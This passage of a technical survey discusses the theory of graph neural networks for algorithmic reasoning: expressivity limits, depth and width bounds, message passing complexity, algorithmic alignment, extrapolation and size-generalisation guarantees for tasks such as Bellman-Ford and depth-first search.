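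The number of passes was also close to what the theory predicts. A contradiction in 2-SAT can be a long chain of implications, and each pass can double the length covered by joining two chains. The hardest instances with 500 variables contained contradictions 256 to 511 implications deep, compared with at most 16 in training. The theoretical construction needs nine passes for a chain of 511, and the trained blocks needed 10 to 12 to get every instance right at 500 variables. At 24 variables, they needed 6.

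Mohsenvand compared solvable and unsolvable instances of parity equations built on two graphs, one of them the cube. The network's output was exactly the same for solvable and unsolvable instances after every pass. The paper's main text describes this network as trained, but the caption of the plotted test specifies 20 settings of random weights without training. The discrepancy matters little here because the theorem covers all weights. To check that the network responded to its input, Mohsenvand also gave it an instance with an obvious contradiction, and its output changed.

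Training results alone would have been much less conclusive than the theorem, because a score of 50% on parity equations could also come from too few examples, an unsuitable learning rate or too few passes. A researcher might have spent months trying to improve the score. The theorem makes those attempts unnecessary for any network of this kind.

The theorem did not guarantee success on 2-SAT. Weights that solve every instance also existed for an earlier run, but the block learned a rule that found only contradictions of up to about 24 to 31 implications. That run used a higher learning rate and more passes than the training instances needed. Mohsenvand attributes the failure to the extra passes, which removed the need to double the length covered in each pass. But the learning rate also differed, and the earlier run trained only one block.

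The theorem also doesn't cover networks with position features. Identifiers can make solvable parity instances distinguishable from unsolvable ones, so weights that decide them may exist. Even if they do, training may not find them, as the triangle experiment of Bechler-Speicher and colleagues illustrates.

### When more expressive power harms generalisation

Extra expressive power takes more computing time and can also increase errors on new graphs, as Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025) found in *Graph Representational Learning*. They trained a series of networks, from plain message passing to much more expressive designs, to classify graphs by the number of cycles they contain. A network of intermediate power, which used message passing with cycle counts as additional node features, had the lowest test error. The most expressive networks fitted the training graphs but did worse on unseen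 ones.

The ring and the two triangles show how this can happen. Suppose the label is whether every node has exactly two neighbours, and the training set contains the ring but not the triangles. Plain message passing gives both graphs the same output, so a network that has learned the right answer for the ring also gets the triangles right. A more expressive network can give the two graphs different outputs, so it has to learn from other examples that the difference between them is irrelevant. If the label is instead whether the graph contains a triangle, the more expressive network has the advantage, because plain message passing must get one of the two graphs wrong.

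Maskey and colleagues turn this idea into a bound on the difference between training and test error. One part of the bound grows with the network's capacity, which depends on its width, the size of its weights and the largest number of neighbours of any node. The other part grows with the distance from the training graphs to the test graphs:

$$\xi = \max_{G \in \text{test}}\ \min_{H \in \text{train}} d(G, H).$$

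This finds the most similar training graph $H$ for each test graph $G$, then takes the largest of these distances. The distance $d$ compares the trees built by starting at each node and repeatedly following neighbours. For a more expressive network, the trees contain more information, such as the number of cycles through each node. The ring and the triangles are at distance zero with the plain trees, but farther apart once the trees include triangle counts. More expressive power can therefore move the test graphs away from the training graphs, which weakens the bound unless the training set also grows.

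The argument also assumes that similar graphs tend to have similar labels. Maskey and colleagues tested how much this matters by randomizing more and more of the labels in three molecular datasets. The networks could still fit the training labels almost perfectly, but test errors rose sharply. They conclude that a network should be able to detect the differences that matter for the labels and no others.

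A weaker bound only limits how large the gap can be, so it does not prove that a network will do worse. Their experiments also concern labels for whole graphs, whereas most CLRS tasks require an answer at every node and test networks on larger inputs. The results on algorithmic tasks are still compatible with this account. FloydNet overfitted when counting cycles until its designers enlarged the training set. When Mohsenvand compared pair states with node states, pair states made little difference on some CLRS tasks but a large difference on others, including Floyd-Warshall and the dynamic programming tasks, whose textbook algorithms store results for pairs of items.

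## Theories that start from the task

Some theories start from a task, such as finding shortest paths, and derive what a network needs to perform it, whereas the Weisfeiler-Leman hierarchy ranks network designs without reference to any task. Some task-based theories give a minimum number of layers or a minimum vector size, and others predict how many training examples are enough. The strongest results guarantee correct answers on graphs of every size if training on small graphs succeeds.

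### Depth and width

Loukas (2019) proved in *What graph neural networks cannot learn* that a message-passing network can compute any computable function of a connected graph if four conditions hold. Every node needs a unique identifier, and the message and update functions must be able to carry out any computation. The network needs at least as many layers as the graph's diameter, which is the largest number of hops needed to get from one node to another. Its width, the number of entries in a node's vector, must be unlimited.

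After as many layers as the graph's diameter, every node can have a complete description of the graph. Message passing only delivers this description, and the last layer computes each node's answer from it, as an ordinary program would.

Morris, Barrett and Pretorius (2022), in *Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for agents that exchange messages and receive either identifiers or random numbers as extra inputs. In their experiments, these inputs helped when agents with identical observations had to act differently. On other tasks, the inputs sometimes slowed training and led to worse behaviour.

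In real networks, each vector has a limited number of entries, and each entry has a limited number of bits. Suppose a single edge connects two halves of a graph, and a node in one half needs 1,000 bits from the other. If a vector has 32 entries of 8 bits each, at most 256 bits can cross the edge per layer, so the network needs at least four layers, even if the information is only one hop away. *How Hard Is It for Message-Passing GNNs to Simulate One Step* (2024) counts bits across a single edge in this way to study the resources needed to imitate colour refinement.

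Loukas took most of the limits from distributed computing, where researchers had already proved how many rounds a network of computers needs for various problems when each message has a limited length. A GNN whose vectors fit into such messages needs at least as many layers. The table gives the limits for depth $d$, width $w$ and $n$ nodes, leaving out constant factors:

| Task | What a network needs on some graphs |
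|---|---|
| Approximate shortest path, minimum spanning tree or minimum cut | $d\sqrt{w} \ge \sqrt{n}/\log n$ |
| Detect a cycle of a given even length | $dw \ge \sqrt{n}/\log n$ |
| Detect a cycle of a given odd length, five or more | $dw \ge n/\log n$ |
| Compute the diameter | $dw \ge n/\log n$ |
| Find a largest independent set, with constant width | $d \ge n^2/\log^2 n$ |

For shortest paths, a graph with four times as many nodes requires about twice the depth at the same width, ignoring the logarithm. Halving the depth requires vectors four times as wide. The limit applies even to graphs whose diameter grows only like $\log n$, so the number of hops to the target is not the only obstacle.

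A network must meet these limits to handle the worst-case graphs, but one that meets them may still fail. The limits leave out constant factors, so they give no threshold for a 64-node test. They also assume that messages follow the edges of the input graph. The standard CLRS networks connect all nodes, which removes the bottlenecks. The limits are therefore more relevant to the sparse networks of SALSA-CLRS.

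Loukas trained 240 networks of various depths and widths to detect four-node cycles. Even small networks could reach 100% accuracy on graphs of up to 16 nodes. On larger graphs none exceeded 95%, and on the largest, with about 40 nodes, the best stayed below 80%. The trend agrees with the theory, but training may have failed to find better weights.

A benchmark could separate these explanations by using pairs of dense clusters joined by a single edge and varying only the width of the network. If the number of bits is the problem, wider vectors should restore accuracy without extra layers.

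### Message passing complexity

A worst-case limit does not say how hard a task is on an ordinary graph. Kemper, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2025), in *What Expressivity Theory Misses*, measure the difficulty on each graph separately. They run colour refinement but let messages get lost at random. A node with $r$ neighbours receives $r+1$ messages per round, including one from itself, and each survives with probability $1/(r+1)$. After $L$ rounds, the node's colour may or may not contain enough information to determine the correct answer $f_v$. The message passing complexity (MPC) of the task is

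$$\mathrm{MPC}(f_v, G) = -\log P\big[\text{the colour of } v \text{ after } L \text{ rounds determines } f_v(G)\big].$$

Suppose every node has three neighbours, and the task is to output at $v$ a feature of a node $D$ hops away. If there is only one shortest route and the network has exactly $D$ layers, the feature reaches $v$ only if $D$ successive messages all get through, each with probability 1/4. The complexity is then $D \ln 4$, which is 1.4 for one hop and 6.9 for five. It is infinite if the network has fewer than $D$ layers, or if colour refinement could not determine the answer even if no messages were lost. The measure therefore keeps the impossibility results of the Weisfeiler-Leman account.

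In their main experiment, Kemper and colleagues trained networks with five layers on this task. At a distance of five hops, which five layers are just enough to cover, every design failed except one. Even designs strictly more expressive than ordinary message passing failed. The exception was a simple network with a virtual node, an extra node connected to all the others. A virtual node doesn't let the network distinguish more graphs, but it shortens every route to at most two hops. With a virtual node, the complexity is at most $2\log n$ at any distance, while with standard message passing it grows at least in proportion to the distance.

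Another task only required each node to remember its own initial feature. On random graphs with three neighbours per node, most designs became less accurate as the researchers added layers, in exactly the order that the complexity measure predicts. Two designs stayed perfect at every depth because they had residual connections, which pass a node's old vector on unchanged. The measure doesn't account for such details, so it would probably also overstate the difficulty for Triplet-GMPNN, whose gates let a node keep its old vector.

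In a third task, the network had to identify all the nodes on a cycle passing through a given node. Every node had a unique label, so all the message-passing designs could solve the task in principle. Designs with built-in information about cycles did better. This is consistent with their lower complexity, but is not explained by a theory in which the task is possible for all the designs.

The measure has a weakness on algorithmic tasks because it gives every message the same chance of surviving. In Bellman-Ford, only the message with the smallest distance matters, and minimum aggregation can pass it on no matter how many others arrive. Because the measure does not depend on the aggregation function, it cannot explain why maximum aggregation beat sum aggregation on every CLRS task. Kemper and colleagues recommend comparing the measure's values as one factor changes, rather than using a single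 value to judge whether a network can solve a task.

CLRS tests change several factors at once. A more controlled test would keep the graph size and degree fixed and increase only the distance that information has to travel. A second task could require the network to reproduce its input after many steps, which would show whether a low score on a long algorithm comes from forgetting.

### Why depth-first search takes many steps

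Depth-first search is difficult for a different reason. Even a parallel computer with the whole graph in memory probably cannot run it quickly in the order that CLRS-30 requires.

Suppose a ring's nodes are numbered 1 to $n$ in order, and a search starts at node 1 and always takes the lowest-numbered option. Breadth-first search records node 1 as the predecessor of node $n$, because the two are adjacent. Depth-first search goes to node 2 first and follows the ring round, so it reaches node $n$ from node $n-1$. If any edge on that route is missing, it enters node $n$ from node 1 instead. In depth-first search, the predecessor of node $n$ therefore depends on edges all over the graph, even though node $n$ is next to the start.

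A parallel computer could still solve this example quickly by checking whether the long route exists. The difficulty comes from graphs with many such detours, each of which depends on the nodes the search has already visited. John Reif proved in 1985 that depth-first search with a fixed order of neighbours is P-complete. This means that a fast parallel procedure can translate every problem solvable in polynomial time into a question about which of two nodes the search visits first. A fast parallel method for the search would therefore give one for all of these problems, which would be a great surprise.

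Shortest paths can be computed quickly in parallel, because joining pairs of known routes in each round doubles the number of edges a route can span. Nobody knows a comparably fast parallel method for ordered depth-first search.

Loukas's universality theorem is consistent with this. The theorem puts no limit on the computation inside a layer, so once a node has collected the whole graph, it can run the entire search in one layer. The search still takes many sequential steps, but they don't add to the number of layers.

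Reif's result depends on the fixed order. If any valid depth-first tree is acceptable, there is a fast randomised parallel method for undirected graphs, which Aggarwal and Anderson published in 1988. CLRS-30 accepts only the tree that follows the position feature, so it tests the version that is hard to parallelise.

A benchmark could plot the smallest number of steps a trained network needs to get every answer right against graph size. For shortest paths, this number might grow only logarithmically if the network keeps a state for each pair of nodes. It should grow faster for ordered depth-first search on graphs with long chains of detours. Random graphs may not show this faster growth, because the P-completeness of ordered depth-first search concerns the worst cases.

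### Algorithmic alignment

Resource limits rule some networks out, but they do not predict which of the rest will learn a task easily. *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* addresses this by defining algorithmic alignment. It compares ordinary neural networks, Deep Sets and GNNs, which can all approximate the same functions on sets of limited size but perform very differently on new examples.

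The definition divides a network into $n$ modules, the small neural networks inside it. Suppose that replacing the modules with functions $f_1, \dots, f_n$ makes the whole network carry out an algorithm $g$. Each function has a sample complexity $C(f_i, \epsilon, \delta)$, the number of examples a module needs to learn it to within an error of $\epsilon$, with a chance of failure of at most $\delta$. (More exactly, the learned function has to be that accurate on a share $1-\delta$ of inputs.) The network aligns with the algorithm at level $M$ if

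$$n \cdot \max_i C(f_i, \epsilon, \delta) \le M.$$

A smaller $M$ means better alignment. If a network has four modules and the hardest step takes 500 examples to learn, then $M$ is 2,000. A network whose single module has to learn the entire algorithm might need 100,000 examples.

Under three assumptions, $M$ examples are enough for the whole network to learn $g$, with an error and a failure rate larger only by constant factors. The first assumption is that small changes in the training inputs cause only small changes in what a module learns. The second is that the modules are trained one after another, each with the outputs of the earlier ones as inputs and the correct intermediate results as targets. The third is that the learned functions are Lipschitz, meaning that their output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their input.

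Training on final answers alone violates the second assumption. CLRS hints come closer to satisfying it because they supply correct intermediate results, but training still adjusts all steps together. The theorem also assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so it predicts how many examples a network needs, not whether the network will work on larger graphs.

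Bellman-Ford shows what good alignment looks like. Each line of the algorithm has a counterpart in a message-passing network with minimum aggregation:

| Bellman-Ford | Message passing | What training has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Set the source to 0 and all other nodes to infinity | Starting vectors from the encoder | How to read the source mark |
| Repeat for each round | Apply the processor again | Nothing |
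| For every node $v$ | Update all nodes with the same weights | Nothing |
| For every neighbour $u$, compute $d_u + w_{uv}$ | Message function | How to add two numbers |
| Keep the smallest result | Minimum aggregation | Nothing |

An ordinary network that receives the whole graph as one long list would also have to learn the loops, which the GNN gets from its structure.

Many algorithms have the same form as Bellman-Ford. Dynamic programming solves a problem by combining the answers to smaller problems. If $A_k(i)$ is the answer to subproblem $i$ after round $k$, then

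$$A_k(i) = U\big(\{A_{k-1}(j) : j = 1, \dots, n\}\big)$$

for some update rule $U$. A GNN can store each answer in a node's vector and learn $U$, which is easy if the rule is simple.

The experiments used networks that fitted their training data perfectly, so differences in test accuracy came from generalisation. An ordinary network scored 9% at finding the difference between the highest and lowest values in a set, while Deep Sets scored 96%. When the researchers sorted the values first, the task became a single subtraction and the ordinary network scored 100%. Deep Sets processes objects separately, so its score fell to 21% when the task was to find the two objects farthest apart. GNNs scored over 90% on that task.

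The shortest-path task was a game in which the networks also had to learn the costs. Only GNNs with at least four message-passing steps generalised well. Doubling the training set from 40,000 to 80,000 examples improved the accuracy of a four-step GNN by 23%, compared with 0.2% for Deep Sets.

Bellman-Ford needs seven rounds for this game, but GNNs with four and seven steps scored almost the same, at 94% and 95%. The paper explains that a GNN can also align with a faster version of the algorithm. A good score is therefore no evidence that a network follows the algorithm its designers had in mind. The theory is also hard to refute, because a network that learns well may align with an algorithm nobody has considered.

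The last task was to decide whether some of the numbers in a set add up to zero. GNNs did badly, while a network that examined every subset scored 98%. The paper attributes the GNNs' failure to the problem being NP-hard and therefore out of reach for dynamic programming, but NP-hardness alone does not rule out dynamic programming. The knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit, is also NP-hard, and Wittig and colleagues treat it as a shortest-path problem. Their graph has a node for each pairing of the number of items considered and the total weight so far, which is about 1,100 nodes for ten items and a limit of 100. The zero-sum task allows a similar table when the numbers are whole and not too large. The GNNs in the experiment had one node per number, so they had no separate place for each entry of such a table.

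The same reasoning favours pair states for an algorithm like Floyd-Warshall, which has a subproblem for every pair of nodes. In *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, Dudzik and Veličković (2022) questioned whether anyone had really shown that GNNs match dynamic programming. They used category theory, an abstract language for structures and the maps between them, to connect the two beyond individual examples. Their analysis also led to new designs for edge-centred tasks, and they tested these designs on CLRS. According to a later survey, *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024), the exact link is still not fully formalised.

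Researchers could test alignment by training each design on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 graphs and testing it on new graphs of the same size. Better-aligned designs should need fewer examples to reach the same score. On larger test graphs, scores would also depend on extrapolation, which the theory does not cover.

### Straight lines outside the training range

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* strengthens the requirement. To work outside its training range, a network should have modules that only need to learn linear functions.

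The reason is a theorem about ReLU networks, which replace negative values with zero between layers. If a very wide two-layer network is trained by gradient descent in very small steps, its output approaches a straight line as the input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction. The error in the slope shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the distance from the origin. In experiments with more ordinary networks, the outputs became almost straight just outside the training data. A network that has learned $x^2$ up to $x=1$ and continues in a straight line from there will give about 5 at $x=3$, where the correct value is 9.

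Linear extrapolation suits a linear target, such as the message $d_u + w_{uv}$ in a network with minimum aggregation. A second theorem shows that the network recovers a linear function, given enough examples, if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. Shortest-path data do not meet this condition, because distances and edge weights are never negative.

For graph networks, the paper proves extrapolation on one simple task, finding the maximum degree, which is the largest number of neighbours any node has. All nodes have the same features, and the network takes a maximum over the nodes at the end. The training graphs must vary enough in their largest and smallest degrees and in how many nodes have those degrees. Training only on rings, or only on paths, is not enough. The network does not extrapolate well if the final maximum is replaced with a sum.

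For shortest paths, the evidence is experimental. Networks that aggregated messages with a minimum extrapolated better than those that used a sum, including on graphs with structures and edge weights not seen in training. Even with the minimum, errors depended on the training graphs and were lowest when these were neither very sparse nor very dense.

The official CLRS test hardly measures this kind of extrapolation, because its edge weights stay between 0 and 1. Multiplying all the weights by 100 would test it directly, and Mohsenvand's general block failed a similar test on Bellman-Ford.

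### Guarantees for graphs of every size

A theory of learnability has to rule out the possibility that a network fits the training graphs and fails elsewhere. Nerem and colleagues did this for Bellman-Ford with their five-weight network and eight small path graphs. For a neighbour $u$, and as long as no value falls below zero, their formula gives

$$rp\,x_u + rq\,w_{uv} + (rb + c).$$

Three correct answers determine these coefficients. An edge of weight 1 from the source has to give 1, and an edge of weight 2 has to give 2, so $rq = 1$ and $rb + c = 0$. An edge of weight 1 from a node at distance 1 has to give 2, so $rp = 1$. Every neighbour in every graph then contributes exactly $x_u + w_{uv}$, and the minimum selects the smallest sum. This argument assumes exact answers, but the theorem also has to allow for approximate ones.

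Larger networks can fit a few examples in many more ways, so Nerem and colleagues penalise non-zero weights. Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of these weights directly, because the number does not change until a weight reaches exactly zero.

Wittig and colleagues replace the calculation for one formula with a general argument about distances between graphs. It has two requirements:

1. A finite set of training graphs must form a cover, which means that every possible input is within a distance $r$ of one of them.
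2. Both the network $f$ and the target algorithm $g$ must be Lipschitz, so that inputs a small distance apart get similar answers.

Take any input $x$, which consists of a graph and one of its nodes, and let $x_i$ be a training input within distance $r$. Then

$$|f(x)-g(x)| \le |f(x)-f(x_i)| + |f(x_i)-g(x_i)| + |g(x_i)-g(x)|.$$

The first and last terms are small because the two inputs are close together, and the middle term is the training error. Suppose $r$ is 0.01, both functions change by at most 2 per unit of distance, and the training error is at most 0.01 on every example. Then the error is at most $0.02 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.05$ on any graph, however large.

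Training has to keep the network's Lipschitz constant under control. The true constant is hard to compute, so the method uses an upper bound $B$ calculated from the weights. The training loss is the average error plus

$$\eta \max(0,\ B - B^*),$$

where $B^*$ is a bound that suffices for the target and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A low average can hide a large error on one example, so the required loss is stricter for larger training sets.

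Wittig and colleagues prove that finitely many graphs can represent graphs of every size if the input numbers stay within a bounded range and the network aggregates messages by mean, maximum, minimum or a suitably normalised sum. After $K$ steps, a node's answer depends only on its surroundings within $K$ hops. The results of mean, maximum and minimum aggregation also do not grow with the number of identical messages, so a finite collection of surroundings can come close to all others.

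Ordinary sum aggregation does not qualify because it can count neighbours, which keeps complete graphs of different sizes too far apart for a finite cover. Limiting the number of neighbours removes this obstacle.

### Which algorithms the guarantee covers

The general theorem applies most completely to PageRank, which scores each node using the scores of its neighbours. Each step multiplies the remaining error by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.85, 29 steps bring the error below 0.01 on a graph of any size, so a network with a fixed number of layers can approximate the full result at every node.

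Bellman-Ford has no such fixed number of steps. On a graph of any size, a network with $K$ layers is guaranteed to find only the shortest paths that have at most $K$ edges. Similarly, for the knapsack problem, the guarantee covers any weight limit but only a bounded number of items, because each item requires another layer.

For Bellman-Ford, Wittig and colleagues also specify the training set. To learn $K$ steps, $K+1$ path graphs are enough, so two steps require only three graphs. The network has $K$ layers and minimum aggregation, and the source must carry a mark. The penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, with a different factor for each layer, so that gradient descent can minimise it. If the total loss comes within $\epsilon < \tfrac12$ of its lowest possible value, the error for a distance $x$ is at most

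$$\epsilon\,(x+1)$$

on any graph. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a true distance of 9 could be off by at most 1.

The proof simplifies the network by allowing only one number in each aggregated message. The penalty strength and the edge weights in the training graphs grow exponentially with $K$. Even if they only doubled with each step, they would be about a million times larger after 20 steps. Wittig and colleagues acknowledge that this growth may be prohibitive and outline ways around it.

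The most important gap is that no theorem here shows that gradient descent reaches the required loss. The general theorem proves that a suitable training set exists but does not construct one, and finding one may take a great deal of computation. It also assumes that the network can approximate the target closely without $B$ growing too large, which is difficult to show for standard neural networks.

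In experiments, gradient descent did find weights that worked on larger graphs. Wittig and colleagues trained networks for two or three steps of Bellman-Ford and tested them on up to 1,024 nodes. The table shows the average relative error with three different penalties:

| Penalty | 64 nodes | 256 nodes | 1,024 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values, weighted by layer | 0.0032 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
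| Absolute values, unweighted | 0.0061 | 0.0054 | 0.0056 |
| Squared values | 0.0336 | 0.0343 | 0.0369 |

The penalty from the theorem gives the lowest error, though the unweighted version also works well. With a penalty on squared values, the standard deviation of the results across the three training runs exceeded their mean. Error does not grow with graph size under either penalty on absolute values. This supports the theory, but two or three steps involve only nodes within two or three hops, so the experiment does not test long paths, on which many CLRS networks fail.

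A benchmark based on these theorems would increase the number of steps as well as the number of nodes. It would also report the full training loss beside the test error, because CLRS scores alone cannot distinguish between two explanations for a poor test score. If the loss stayed above the theorem's threshold, poor optimisation could be the cause. If the loss was below the threshold, the network or the data must have violated one of the assumptions.

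Researchers can avoid the question of gradient descent by checking a network after training. Mohsenvand trained cold blocks to answer questions such as whether one person is another's ancestor, using statements about families that a language model had read. Each trained layer amounts to a finite table, so two finite checks on its weights can decide whether it is correct for any number of statements. All 23 layers that had learned the task passed, and Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, confirmed the proof for nine of them. The checks don't cover the language model's reading of the statements, so a misread sentence can still lead to a wrong answer.
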